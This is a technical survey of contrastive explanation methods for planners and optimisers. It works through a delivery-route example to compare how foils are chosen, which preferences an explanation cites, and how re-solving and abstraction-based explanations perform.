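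A delivery firm could do the same with its records of past routes. Suppose it infers from them that dispatchers act as though avoiding the toll and keeping the break each had a weight of 12. B scores highest under those weights, so it becomes the predicted foil.

Buçinca and colleagues tested their approach in an experiment with 628 people. Participants first chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters in one of five conditions, and finally for five more without help. The researchers simulated the AI and had it recommend the right exercise for 10 of the 14 characters. The last column of the table adjusts for how well participants did at the start.

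| Condition | Correct during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with reasons, no foil | 58% | 39% |
| Random exercise as foil | 54% | 41% |
| Participant's own first answer as foil | 57% | 43% |
| Predicted choice as foil | 56% | 47% |

People who saw a predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw reasons without a foil, and chose about as accurately while they had the AI's help. The advantage of predicted foils over random ones was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice. A random delivery route would probably be a much worse foil.

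Using the participant's own first answer as the foil removes the need to predict one, but it didn't produce significantly more learning than the predicted foil. Participants in that condition also felt less competent and less free to choose, which is some reason not to make users state an alternative before they see the plan.

Participants learned to choose more like the expert, but the experiment didn't test whether they could tell what the AI was optimising. A dispatcher needs to know what the planner is optimising before she can judge whether its weights match her own.

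The model was also only moderately accurate, correctly predicting which of two exercises a person would prefer 69% of the time. For 50 new characters, the public's and the expert's weights led to the same exercise in 60% of cases. When the two choices matched in the experiment, the system used the public model's second choice as the foil, but still told participants that many people would choose it. The researchers suggest training a separate model for each user, which would require a record of that user's decisions.

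### When the foil flatters the plan

The researchers also had the AI make four errors. Each time, it recommended the wrong answer that people were most likely to give, and the foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Participants with a predicted foil followed the bad advice 58% of the time, the same as those who saw no foil. Earlier studies had suggested that a second option might make people rely less on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues think it didn't help here because the foil was even worse than the recommendation, so participants compared two poor options and took the better one.

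Showing a foil also made people more likely to choose it. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the predicted foil 17% of the time if they saw it, compared with 8% if they saw no foil. They chose random foils at a similar rate, so showing an alternative may promote it, whatever its quality.

Using a Pareto-optimal foil rules out the most obvious way to flatter the chosen plan, which is to compare it with one that is worse at everything. The choice of foil can still flatter the plan in other ways. Plan A beats B by 8 points and C by only 3, and both foils are Pareto-optimal. A firm that wanted its planner to look good could always show B without saying anything false. Sukkerd and colleagues' method would show C, because it looks for the alternative that gives up least on the other concerns.

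But it uses the planner's own weights to measure what the alternative gives up. Suppose the dispatcher thinks the toll and the break should each weigh 12, which makes B the best plan for her. The method still shows her C, which loses the break. She may conclude that avoiding the toll always means losing the driver's break, and accept A. Explanations of this kind helped participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' user study judge whether a plan suited their priorities, but they can't show the dispatcher that B is better if they never include B. A predicted foil could show her this if the model had learned her weights correctly.

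The methods also differ in what they require. Sukkerd and colleagues' method needs no data about users, but it needs up to one extra optimisation per concern, and each may take as long as the original or longer. Winikoff's needs almost no computation if the agent already has a goal tree, but a route planner usually doesn't have one. Predicting the foil takes one extra optimisation with the user's estimated weights, plus enough past decisions to estimate them. A firm that has those records could show the dispatcher both B and C, so that she sees how A compares with the route she expected and with the best toll-free route. Together, the two comparisons involve all five preferences.

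## Which preferences to mention when two plans are compared

Plans A and B differ on four preferences. An explanation of the choice could tell the dispatcher about all four, only the three that favour A, or just one that would have been enough for the planner to choose A. A relevance standard is a rule for deciding which preferences to mention.

No published work seems to define several such standards for plans and compare them. The five below come from separate works on scheduling, reinforcement learning, decision-making and classifiers, most of which use other names for them. Some fields have barely studied the question. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) surveys explanation methods for answer set programming, in which a user writes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. It reports no method designed to explain why a solution is best, and suggests explaining instead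 why no better one exists. That would help answer "why A?" but not "why A rather than B?".

### Five standards applied to the delivery

All five standards start from how much each preference contributes to A's lead over the foil. With B as the foil, the contribution of preference i is

cᵢ = wᵢ(sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B))

A positive contribution supports plan A and a negative one supports plan B, the foil. Arriving before noon contributes 5, quiet roads 4, the electric van 2, avoiding the toll −3 and the driver's break 0. Let n be the total weight supporting B, here 3, and let m be the margin by which A wins, here 11 − 3 = 8.

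| Standard | What the explanation mentions | Why A rather than B? | Why A rather than C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | every i with cᵢ ≠ 0 | noon, quiet roads, electric van, toll | break, toll |
| Support | every i with cᵢ > 0 | noon, quiet roads, electric van | break |
| Sufficiency | a smallest set of supporting preferences whose contributions total more than n | noon alone, or quiet roads alone | break |
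| But-for | every i with cᵢ ≥ m | nothing | break |
| Joint removal | a smallest set of supporting preferences whose contributions total more than m | noon and quiet roads together | break |

With C as the foil, four of the five standards lead to the same answer, because the break is the only preference that favours A. The standards lead to different answers when B is the foil, because three preferences favour A and overlap in what they achieve.

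The last two standards involve deleting preferences, which here means removing a preference from the objective and rescoring the same two plans. Rescoring does not determine whether the planner would then return a third plan, which would require solving the whole problem again.

### Mentioning every difference

The difference standard leaves out only what can't affect the comparison, such as the driver's break when the foil is B. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) gives the general principle that, in an additive comparison, anything on which two options are equal can be ignored. Winikoff describes a contrastive question as a filter on the full explanation, and the difference standard filters out about as little as possible.

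Erwig and Kumar (2024), in *Explanations for combinatorial optimization problems*, apply the same idea to the output of optimisation programs. In their example, four investors bid for four new basketball teams, and each investor can have only one team. The best assignment earns 177, in tens of millions of dollars. Bayer made the highest bid, 80 for Las Vegas, but didn't get the team. If the program gives Las Vegas to Bayer and assigns the other teams as well as it can, the total is 172. Two of the four assignments are the same in both solutions, so the explanation can concentrate on the other two. Moving Bayer from Montreal to Las Vegas gains 15, but moving the Glazer family from Las Vegas to Montreal loses 20. Bayer can see from these figures whose bid prevented it from getting Las Vegas, which it couldn't see from the two totals.

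The algorithm in *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) extracts only the differences between two plans, partly so that the robot's explanation takes less time.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, apply the difference standard to programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They split the reward into named types, such as landing safely and saving fuel in a simulated moon landing. To explain why the program chose one action over another, they calculate the difference between the two actions' expected rewards for each type. They show these differences in a bar chart, where each bar is a reason for or against the chosen action.

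Those bars are predictions and can be wrong. One training method produced an agent that stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. When the researchers looked at each reward type separately, they found that the agent's learned values included future gold that it would never collect while stuck there. A planner that scores complete plans avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a plan uses the toll road.

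The difference standard can make explanations too long. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a computer game, Dota 2, whose reward combines more than ten quantities, and they worry that a full chart would overwhelm people. Four preferences are manageable, but the dispatcher would still have to work out that the electric van made no difference to which plan the planner chose.

### Mentioning only what favours the chosen plan

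Under the support standard, the dispatcher hears that A arrives before noon, keeps to quiet roads and uses the electric van. These are all true, and all reasons to prefer A. But she would hear the same explanation if the toll weighed 1 or 5 instead of 3, or if B had no advantages at all. The explanation leaves out the disadvantages of choosing A, which are what prompted her question.

*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) defines a family of "lean" explanations, which refer only to goals, preferences and alternatives and leave out the reasoning that led to the decision. To explain why a decision is Pareto-optimal, a lean explanation lists some goals that the decision meets. For each alternative that meets any goal outside that list, it then names one goal that the decision meets and the alternative does not.

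In one of their examples, a traveller wants somewhere to stay in London that is cheap, near and clean. The John Howard Hotel is near and clean, the Imperial College halls are cheap and clean, and the Ritz is only clean. The lean explanation for the hotel is that it is clean and, unlike the halls, near, while the one for the halls is that they are clean and, unlike the hotel, cheap. Both explanations are correct, so neither gives the traveller a reason to choose one place over the other.

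For the delivery, an explanation of this kind could be that A uses the electric van and B doesn't. This proves that B doesn't beat A outright, but it doesn't explain why A won, because the van has a weight of 2 and the toll has a weight of 3. Under the support standard, the explanation at least lists all three of A's advantages, which together outweigh the toll.

Some lean explanations also list the goals that a decision misses. Fan and Toni use these when a decision meets every goal that any alternative meets. No alternative could have met the missed goals either, so choosing that decision didn't mean giving them up.

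### Mentioning just enough to win

An explanation can show that A beats B by mentioning only enough preferences in A's favor to outweigh the 3 points for avoiding the toll. Arriving before noon or taking quiet roads is enough by itself, but using the electric van is not.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the smallest set that does this a minimal sufficient explanation. When contributions are additive, the program can easily find one by taking the supporting reasons from largest to smallest and stopping as soon as their total exceeds n. If several sets are equally small, it chooses the one with the largest total, which for A and B would be noon.

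The explanation also includes some opposing reasons. Let v be the total of the cited supporting reasons without the smallest of them. The program looks for the smallest set of opposing reasons whose total exceeds v, which shows that the cited supporting reasons would no longer outweigh the opposing ones if any were removed. With noon as the only cited reason, v = 5 − 5 = 0, so the toll qualifies and the dispatcher is told that A arrives before noon but incurs the toll. The explanation may still omit some drawbacks. If a single advantage worth 20 outweighed drawbacks worth 3, 4 and 5, v would again be 0, and the explanation would mention only the drawback worth 5.

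*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant that always states the full cost. In these problems, several agents each control some of the decisions and together try to minimise a total cost, for instance when scheduling meetings for different people. A user asks why a variable has one value and not another, and the explanation compares the costs of the two.

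In their small example, a variable has the value 1 and the user asks why it isn't 0. The value 1 costs 2 in total, 1 from each of two constraints. The value 0 would cost 5, with 2 from one constraint and 3 from the other. A third constraint doesn't involve this variable, so its cost is the same either way and the explanation ignores it. A shorter explanation also leaves out the alternative's cost of 2, because its cost of 3 alone is more than the chosen value's total. To find the shortest explanation, the system adds up the alternative's costs from highest to lowest until they at least equal the chosen value's total.

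The delivery fits this scheme if each violated preference adds its weight to a plan's cost. A has a cost of 3 because of the toll, and B has a cost of at least 5 because it arrives after noon. The explanation can be shortened only by leaving out costs of the alternative, so it must still mention the toll. However, Rachmut and colleagues accept an explanation in which the two costs are equal, which shows that the alternative is no better but not that it is worse.

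How much explanation is enough also depends on what the listener assumes about the preferences it omits. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare their definition with an earlier, stricter one, in which the listener assumes the worst about any omitted reason. Suppose the dispatcher knew only the five weights and had to allow for B winning on every unmentioned preference. Mentioning only noon would then be far from enough, because noon gives A 5 and the other four preferences could give B 15. She would need to hear about at least three preferences, for example noon, quiet roads and the break. The first two give A a lead of 9, the plans are equal on the break, and the toll and the van together could give B no more than 5. The break, which every other standard leaves out when B is the foil, is now useful because she learns that B has no advantage on it.

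A sufficient explanation can also mislead by giving only one of several equally good answers. If the dispatcher hears only about the noon preference, she may ring the customer, move the delivery to the afternoon and expect the planner to prefer B. But A still beats B by 12 to 9 without that preference. The explanation left out that quiet roads would also have been enough.

This also happens without weights. In formal argumentation, where programs decide which of several conflicting arguments to accept, *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) includes a case in which either of two arguments is enough on its own to explain why a third isn't accepted. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) disputes the common assumption that smaller explanations are better. In its example, Bob comes home to find less milk in the carton than he left, because Charlie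 and Dana have both been stealing it. It seems right to tell him about both thefts, although either would explain why there is less. Likewise, the dispatcher would have been better off hearing that A arrives before noon and keeps to quiet roads, and that either is enough to outweigh the toll.

### Deleting preferences, one at a time or together

The but-for standard tests whether A could have won without a given preference. Deleting a supporting preference lowers A's lead by its contribution, so A stops beating B only if that contribution is at least m, which is 8. None is that large:

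| Deleted preference | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive before noon | 12 | 9 |
| Keep to quiet roads | 13 | 9 |
| Use the electric van | 15 | 9 |

The standard therefore picks out no preference. A careless system might report that no preference explains the choice, even though the preferences favoring A are more than enough to justify choosing it.

Redundant reasons always have this effect. A preference passes the but-for test exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. Deleting a preference leaves intact any sufficient set that doesn't contain it, so A still wins if there is such a set. If every sufficient set contains the preference, the remaining preferences can't be sufficient, and A no longer wins. Noon and quiet roads are each sufficient alone, so no preference belongs to both sets and none passes the test.

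The but-for standard can leave nothing to mention even when the sufficient sets overlap. Suppose three preferences worth 2 each favour one plan and a single preference worth 3 favours the other. Any two of the three outweigh the opposing preference, so no single one of them is necessary.

The standard is more likely to give an empty answer when the margin is wide, because each contribution then has to reach a higher threshold. It works well for A and C, where A wins by only 3, which is less than the weight of the break. The standard is therefore least informative when the chosen plan wins easily, which is also when an explanation should be easiest to give.

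Joint removal handles redundancy by deleting several preferences at once. B wins only if the deleted contributions total more than 8. Noon and quiet roads total 9, so deleting both leaves A with 8 and B with 9. Noon and the van total only 7, and quiet roads and the van only 6, so deleting either pair leaves A ahead.

This answer is closely related to the sufficient sets, because every set whose removal makes B win must contain at least one member of each. If a removal set contained no member of some sufficient set, that sufficient set would remain, and A would still win because that set alone outweighs everything in B's favour. Mathematicians call a set that overlaps every set in a collection a *hitting set*. Because {noon} and {quiet roads} are both sufficient, any removal set must contain both noon and quiet roads.

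The converse is almost true. If a set hits every sufficient set, removing its preferences leaves no sufficient set, so A no longer beats B. But the plans may then be tied, and the definition requires the foil to win.

For a dispatcher who wants to send the van by B, joint removal is the most practical of the five because it identifies the preferences she would have to give up. But a smallest set is only the one with the fewest preferences, and she may find it harder to drop one promise to a customer than two wishes of her own. Joint removal also leaves out the toll, as the support standard does.

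### Results about classifiers

Much of the theory of necessary and sufficient reasons concerns classifiers, programs that assign a case to a category by its features. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine properties that an explanation method might have and shows which of them are compatible.

One example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. When it is hot, it always chooses the beach. The heat is a *necessary reason* for this choice, meaning that any change to it would change the decision. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema, and this decision has no necessary reason. Changing the temperature to hot would lead to the beach, but changing it to mild would still lead to the cinema. Similarly, a friend who liked skiing would go to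 the mountains, but one who liked climbing would still go to the cinema. Even changing both features doesn't guarantee a different decision, since a skier on a mild day also goes to the cinema.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that this problem is unavoidable in general. No method can do all of the following for every classifier: always return an explanation, build it only from features of the case at hand, and guarantee that any change to those features alters the decision.

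A comparison of two plans can be treated as a classifier whose features are the five preferences, each either counted or deleted, and whose output is whether A beats B. The sets of preferences whose deletion changes the output are then necessary reasons in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, and for A and B the smallest such set is the joint-removal answer. Because their definition allows a necessary reason to contain several features, it corresponds to joint removal rather than to the but-for standard.

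The impossibility result does not carry over to this case. In the cinema example, the problem arose because features had three possible values, so a feature could change in more than one way. A preference that either counts or doesn't can change in only one way. Joint removal also has a guaranteed fallback, because deleting every preference that supports A leaves nothing to offset the toll. It fails only if no preference favours the foil, in which case the plans end up tied.

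The guarantee fails if the dispatcher can adjust the weights instead of deleting preferences. A weight can take any value, and raising the weight for noon only increases A's lead, so every set of preferences can be changed in some way that leaves the outcome the same. The people who maintain a planner will probably adjust weights more often than they delete preferences.

The word "sufficient" is used in two ways. Amgoud and Cooper call a change a *sufficient reason* if it is enough to produce a different decision. In their introduction, Alice earns $20,000 and doesn't qualify for a loan but would have qualified with $35,000. Under the sufficiency standard for plans, a set of preferences is sufficient if it is enough to keep the decision as it is.

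Removing preferences from a planning problem also differs from changing the features of a case given to a classifier. The classifier just assigns the changed case a category. The planner chooses again among all feasible plans, so comparing A with B can't show whether it would choose either of them.

### When preferences have a strict order

Some systems rank preferences instead of weighing them. They compare two plans on the highest-ranked preference that separates them and ignore all lower-ranked ones. *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016) illustrates this with journeys. The highest priority is the number of legs that involve walking through an area with a bad crime rating, and the distance walked matters only when journeys tie on every higher-ranked preference.

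Suppose the delivery firm ranked its five preferences in the order of their weights: break, noon, quiet roads, toll, electric van. A and B both keep the break, so A wins on noon. That does not by itself make noon the only relevant preference, because A would still win on quiet roads if the firm deleted the noon preference. The five standards give the same answers as before.

If the firm moves the toll up to third place, above quiet roads, A still wins because of noon. Without noon, B would win because of the toll, since no number of lower-ranked preferences, such as quiet roads and the electric van, can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Noon therefore becomes the only smallest sufficient set, the only but-for reason and the whole joint-removal set. If the firm instead used weights in the same order, say 4 for the toll, 3 for quiet roads and 2 for the van, A would still win without noon, by 5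 to 4.

If the preferences are strictly ranked, so that no two share a rank, one preference is always enough to explain the choice, because the chosen plan can win only if its highest-ranked advantage ranks above every preference that favours the foil.

A ranking can also be rewritten as weights, as *Computing Preferred Answer Sets by Meta-Interpretation in Answer Set Programming* shows. Each level's weight must exceed the sum of all lower weights. For the firm's original order, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, and every formula in the table still applies. A scores 29, B scores 18 and C scores 15. B now ranks above C because nothing can compensate for C's missed break. A dispatcher who asked for the best toll-free plan would now get B, so changing from weights to ranks alters the foil as well as the reasons.

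*Arguing for Decisions* (2013) proposes a way to compare actions that only requires sorting goals into levels of importance. One action is better than another if it does better on some goal and the other does no better on any goal that is at least as important. The preferences for noon and quiet roads both pass this test against the toll, and the preference for the van fails it. Under this rule, advantages on less important goals can't outweigh an advantage on a more important one, however many there are.

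Fan and Toni let people rank whole sets of goals. In one example, a goal outranks each of two others but not the two together. A strict ranking of single goals can't express this, but weights of 3, 2 and 2 can. The lean explanation for the winning decision cites both of the lower-ranked goals, since neither would have been enough alone.

### Choosing reasons for a schedule

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical example of ranked preferences. It describes EXPRES, a system built to explain desk bookings at J.P. Morgan when the bank had fewer desks than employees. The bank ranked four types of preference: a minimum number of days in the office, a desk on the day of an important meeting, a desk on the same day as a colleague, and a preferred day of the week. The scheduler first keeps the schedules that satisfy the most preferences of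 the top type, then narrows these down by the second type, and so on.

When an employee asks why she didn't get a certain day, EXPRES gives one reason for each person who got it. The reason must be a satisfied preference that concerns that person's desk and ranks at least as high as her own preference. If several preferences qualify, an optimisation program picks the reasons with the highest ranks overall.

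The paper's example has eight employees and five desks. Edith would like to come in on Thursday. Bob wants a desk on all five days and has a meeting that Thursday. Both of Bob's preferences outrank Edith's. If he got a desk that day and she didn't, EXPRES would cite only his five-day minimum, because the bank ranks it above meetings. Edith wouldn't learn that Bob's meeting was also a sufficient reason.

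Like the support standard, EXPRES cites only preferences that the schedule satisfies, but it gives one reason for each person's desk instead of every reason in favour. Omitting the unsatisfied preferences does less harm here than in the delivery example, because Edith's question already names one of them. She may still not learn which others the schedule fails to satisfy.

A reason can also count as valid in EXPRES even if it didn't affect whether Edith got the desk. EXPRES checks that Bob's preference ranks high enough and concerns his desk that day, but not that Edith would have got the desk if Bob hadn't had that preference. Someone else might have taken his place, or his meeting might have kept him there anyway. For preferences of equal rank, Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that a reason suggests there was an equally good schedule in which the employee would have got what she wanted.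 She might reasonably ask why she didn't get that one.

If EXPRES runs again with its earlier answer ruled out, it produces the next best set of reasons. The researchers suggest this for users who don't share the bank's ranking, but it would also let Edith see that Bob's desk had more than one justification.

In user studies at the bank, employees preferred explanations from EXPRES to ones that people had written. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the rule for choosing reasons. Explanations of the same schedule can differ in wording and length as well as in the reasons they cite, and an employee may like an explanation without knowing whether a different preference would have changed the result.

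### When preferences interact

Every formula in the table relies on adding up separate contributions. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) describes a more general "multilinear" objective, which also assigns values to combinations of preferences. This objective needs 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients for n preferences, so the delivery firm would have to supply 31 numbers instead of five. An analyst may therefore settle for an additive objective even when there is evidence that preferences interact.

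If they do interact, preferences that both plans satisfy no longer cancel out. Suppose the driver's break is worth 6 points on a late delivery but only 4 on an early one, because a driver who finishes early can rest afterwards. Both plans keep the break, but A gets 4 points for it and B gets 6. This reduces A's lead from 8 to 6, so the break is part of the explanation for the difference in scores. The difference standard would leave it out, because it includes only preferences that the plans satisfy differently. A system with such an objective would have to compare the points each plan receives for a preference, not just whether the plan satisfies it.

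Preferences can also substitute for one another. An electric van makes little noise, so keeping to quiet roads may matter less when the firm uses one. Suppose the two together are worth 4 instead of 6, and everything else stays the same. A now leads B by 6. Deleting the van from the objective doesn't change this lead. Deleting quiet roads lowers it by 2, because the van's own 2 points still count, and deleting both lowers it by 4. The van therefore contributes 0 if quiet roads are still in the objective and 2 if they aren't, so a single bar in a chart can't show its contribution.

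Adding reasons from largest to smallest also stops being reliable, because their order can change as the program adds each one. In the worst case, the program would have to score every combination of supporting preferences. The link between removal sets and sufficient sets also requires that counting another supporting preference never reduces A's lead. If satisfying two preferences together could score less than satisfying one of them, a set that puts A ahead by itself might not do so when combined with others. B could then win even though no preference in that sufficient set had been removed.

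## Testing relevance by changing the problem and solving it again

Plans A and B both keep the driver's break, so an explanation that compares only those two plans leaves it out. But if the firm deletes the preference for the break from the objective and the planner solves the whole problem again, it returns C, which wins by 14 points to 11. Deleting any other single preference leaves A in first place.

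| Deleted preference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive before noon | 12 | 9 | 9 | A |
| Keep to quiet roads | 13 | 9 | 10 | A |
| Use the electric van | 15 | 9 | 12 | A |
| Avoid the toll | 17 | 6 | 11 | A |
| Keep the driver's break | 11 | 3 | 14 | C |

Under the re-solving standard, an explanation includes a preference if deleting it and solving again yields a different plan. Here, only the break qualifies. This is a reasonable answer to "why A at all?", because deleting any other single preference would still leave A as the plan, but it is a poor answer to "why A rather than B?". A dispatcher told that the planner chose A over B because of the break would wrongly conclude that the driver misses the break on the usual detour.

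This standard is closely related to the but-for standard. Deleting a preference changes the planner's choice only if some feasible plan then scores higher than A, which means the preference passes the but-for test against that plan. Ties aside, re-solving therefore finds every preference that passes the but-for test against at least one possible foil. No preference passes against B, and only the break passes against C. The planner can find this answer without listing the foils, and it needs only four extra runs. It can skip the toll because A doesn't satisfy that preference, so deleting it leaves A's score unchanged and can't raise any other plan's score.

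The re-solving standard shares the but-for standard's weakness. If C became infeasible, A would beat B whichever single preference the firm deleted, so no preference would count as relevant under the test. Deleting preferences in groups again helps. Without the preferences for noon and quiet roads, B scores 9, A scores 8 and C scores 5, so the joint-removal answer from the two-plan comparison also holds when the planner can choose a third plan. It may not hold in other problems, where a third plan could beat both of the plans being compared.

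A planner can also return a different plan when the deleted preference is irrelevant, because two plans tie or because it stopped searching early. The remedy is to score the old plan on the changed objective and count the deleted preference as relevant only if the new plan scores better than the old one.

Deleting preferences is one way to change a planning problem. Other researchers relax the problem's rules, require combinations of goals, look for constraints that can't all be satisfied at once, or adjust the weights.

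### Relaxing the model until the costs match

Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024), start where the warehouse system stops, after a user has added a constraint and the planner has found a new plan that costs more. Telling her that her constraint caused the difference would not help. So they remove details from both versions of the problem, with and without her constraint, until the best plans for the two cost the same. Whatever they removed is then a cause of the difference.

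Each removal is called an *abstraction*. It may delete a type of fact from the whole model, or only from the conditions for taking an action. It may also let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event happen at any moment. These changes only add possibilities, so every plan that worked before still works and the best plan can't get worse.

In one example, a driver has to take meat to one place and cereals to another, using either a refrigerated truck or an ordinary one. The whole trip takes 25 minutes if the cereals are delivered first and 35 if the meat is. The meat spoils after 22 minutes unless the truck is refrigerated. The planner picks the refrigerated truck and the 25-minute route. A user asks for the ordinary truck, which has to deliver the meat first, so her plan takes 35 minutes. If the meat never spoiled, the ordinary truck could also take the shorter route, and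 both plans would take the same time.

Many other abstractions would also make it vanish. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures to rank them. Let π be the original plan and πᶜ the plan with the user's constraint. The subscript α marks a plan the planner found by solving the problem again after abstraction α. M is a plan's cost, and D is the difference between two costs.

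Convergence = 1 − D(πα, πᶜα) / D(π, πᶜ)

Perturbation = D(π, πα) / M(π)

Convergence is 1 when the abstraction closes the whole gap. Perturbation is 0 when the original problem's best plan costs what it did before. For the two trucks, counting only driving time, the measures come out as follows:

| Abstraction | Best plan with either truck | Best plan with the ordinary truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
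|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 min | 35 min | 0 | 0 |
| Meat never spoils | 25 min | 25 min | 1 | 0 |
| Driving takes no time | 0 min | 0 min | 1 | 1 |

Both abstractions close the gap, but the one that removes driving time does so by making the problem trivial. Krarup and colleagues prefer abstractions with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, which is consistent with their study of how people explain such differences.

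The same arithmetic works for the delivery if a plan's cost is the total weight of the preferences it violates. A then costs 3, and C, the best plan without the toll, costs 6. Deleting the break lowers C's cost to 0, making C the best plan whether or not the dispatcher rules out the toll. Convergence is 1, but perturbation is also 1 (3/3). If the firm instead lowers the weight of the break from 6 to 3, A and C both cost 3, so convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0. Deleting the break therefore changes the problem more than necessary, since the gap closes as soon as the break weighs no more than the toll.

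Convergence can also be negative, although Krarup and colleagues assume that it can't. Deleting the toll preference lowers A's cost to 0 and leaves C's at 6. The gap grows from 3 to 6, so convergence is 1 − 6/3 = −1. This happens whenever an abstraction lowers the original plan's cost more than the constrained plan's, so a program that uses the formula should allow for negative values.

A more serious problem is that an explanation can score well on both measures and still not be sensible. In the 2024 experiments, the search tried 585 combinations of abstractions on the two-truck problem. Of these, 489 brought the two plans' costs within 2 minutes of each other, and eight counted as optimal. The first optimal combination found deleted the fact that records whether goods are in a truck. In the resulting plan, the refrigerated truck stays at the depot and keeps the meat fresh while the ordinary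 truck delivers it. The explanation would be that the ordinary truck could do the job if goods didn't have to be in a truck. Another of the eight abstracted the spoiling time, which is the reason a person would give.

### Making the search shorter

The program must solve two planning problems for every abstraction it tries, and there may be dozens of abstractions to combine. In 2024, Krarup and colleagues used a blind search that tried all single abstractions before any pairs. The first explanation took 20 seconds for the two trucks but 10,295 seconds, nearly three hours, for a planetary rover that the user had forbidden to sample soil or rock. They point out that teams who plan a rover's day already spend hours on it and could wait for an explanation. A delay of hours would be too long for a dispatcher with a van at the gate.

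Their 2026 paper shortens the search in several ways. The program needs to consider each combination of abstractions only once, because the order in which it applies them makes no difference. If a combination closes the gap, the program can skip every larger combination that contains it, because removing more detail can only change the original problem more. The program also keeps only abstractions that add no new actions to the original plan. For example, it can leave out a safety check that every truck must pass, because the rest of the plan stays the same.

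Another rule determines when to stop adding to a combination. If the constrained plan still costs more than the original plan did, removing something else may help, so the search continues. If its cost has already fallen below the original's, the abstraction has changed the original problem as well, and adding to the combination can't undo that. The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this argument, because it continues from combinations that have closed the gap but also changed the original problem. This is probably a mistake, and an implementation should follow the argument instead.

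Krarup and colleagues then compared three ways of deciding which combination to try next. The first favours the smallest remaining gap between the two plans, and the second favours the smallest change in the original plan's cost. The third counts the actions that appear in only one of the original plan and its abstracted version, and favours the lowest count. They tested all three on problems about space station crews, lifts, rovers and depots, limiting each run to two hours or 2,000 combinations.

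| Search order | Time to close the gap | Time to close it without perturbation | Explanations found per problem | Of these, without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 323 s | 429 s | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest remaining gap | 232 s | 339 s | 8 | 8 |
| Smallest change in cost | 252 s | 356 s | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest changed actions | 218 s | 327 s | 6 | 6 |

Counting changed actions was the fastest method, about a third faster than breadth-first search, but it found fewer explanations than the other two. Choosing the smallest remaining gap took only 14 seconds longer to produce a first explanation and found more of them, which is useful when some are as odd as the one about the parked refrigerator. The breadth-first search in this comparison already included the new rules for skipping combinations, so the table shows only the effect of the search order, not how much time the rules save.

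Even the fastest search takes more than three minutes on average, and most of that time is spent solving planning problems, which a better search order can't speed up. The constraints were random and often made the problem unsolvable in ways that took several abstractions to repair, so questions from real users might be easier. Nobody has yet tested whether people find these explanations satisfying.

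### Goals that rule one another out

The two-truck method explains the gap between one pair of plans. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, objects to relying on a single alternative because it may differ from the chosen plan in ways unrelated to the question, as B does when the question is only about the toll. Eifler's explanations instead describe what all plans with the requested property share.

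Oversubscription planning problems have more goals than the available time, fuel or storage allows. When a user asks why the plan doesn't achieve a set of goals Q, the answer has the form "To satisfy Q you have to forgo A". This answer describes a *goal conflict*. Q conflicts with another set of goals R if every feasible plan that achieves all of Q misses at least one goal in R. Testing for a conflict requires searching all feasible plans, but it doesn't involve the weights.

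The program doesn't store each conflict separately. It looks for *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves any smaller selection from the set. Treating the five delivery preferences as goals gives three such sets:

- avoid the toll, keep the break, arrive before noon
- avoid the toll, keep the break, keep to quiet roads
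- avoid the toll, keep the break, use the electric van

To explain why A doesn't avoid the toll, the program takes the toll out of each set and reports what remains. To avoid the toll, the dispatcher would have to give up at least one preference from each of three pairs: the break or noon, the break or quiet roads, and the break or the electric van. She can give up the break, as in plan C, or the other three together, as in plan B. One question shows her both trade-offs without her naming either plan, whereas forbidding the toll and solving again shows her only C.

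She doesn't learn why the planner turned both trade-offs down. The answer would be the same whether avoiding the toll had a weight of 1 or 100. That suits Eifler's setting, in which people don't know their weights in advance and work out what they want by looking at sample plans. In that setting, the answer can also be that the user can have what she wants without giving up any other goal. The sample plan only has to achieve the goals she has insisted on so far, so it may miss others that it could have included. This can't happen with A, because A is Pareto-optimal.

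Finding all the minimal sets can take a lot of computation. Deciding whether even one conflict holds is as hard in the worst case as deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution, and the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Eifler describes two orders for testing sets of goals. One starts with all the goals and removes them until the set becomes achievable, and the other starts with none and adds goals until the set becomes impossible to achieve. Every subset of an achievable set is also achievable, and any set that contains an impossible set is impossible too.

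The delivery has five preferences, which make 32 possible sets. Starting with all five and removing preferences takes 10 tests, while starting with none and adding them takes 28, because most of the sets are achievable. Each test is a separate planning problem. Starting with none may still be quicker in practice, since Eifler notes that finding a plan is often easier than proving that none exists. The tests differ only in their goals, so Eifler's program can avoid some repetition by exploring the reachable situations once, storing them compactly, and checking each set of goals against the result.

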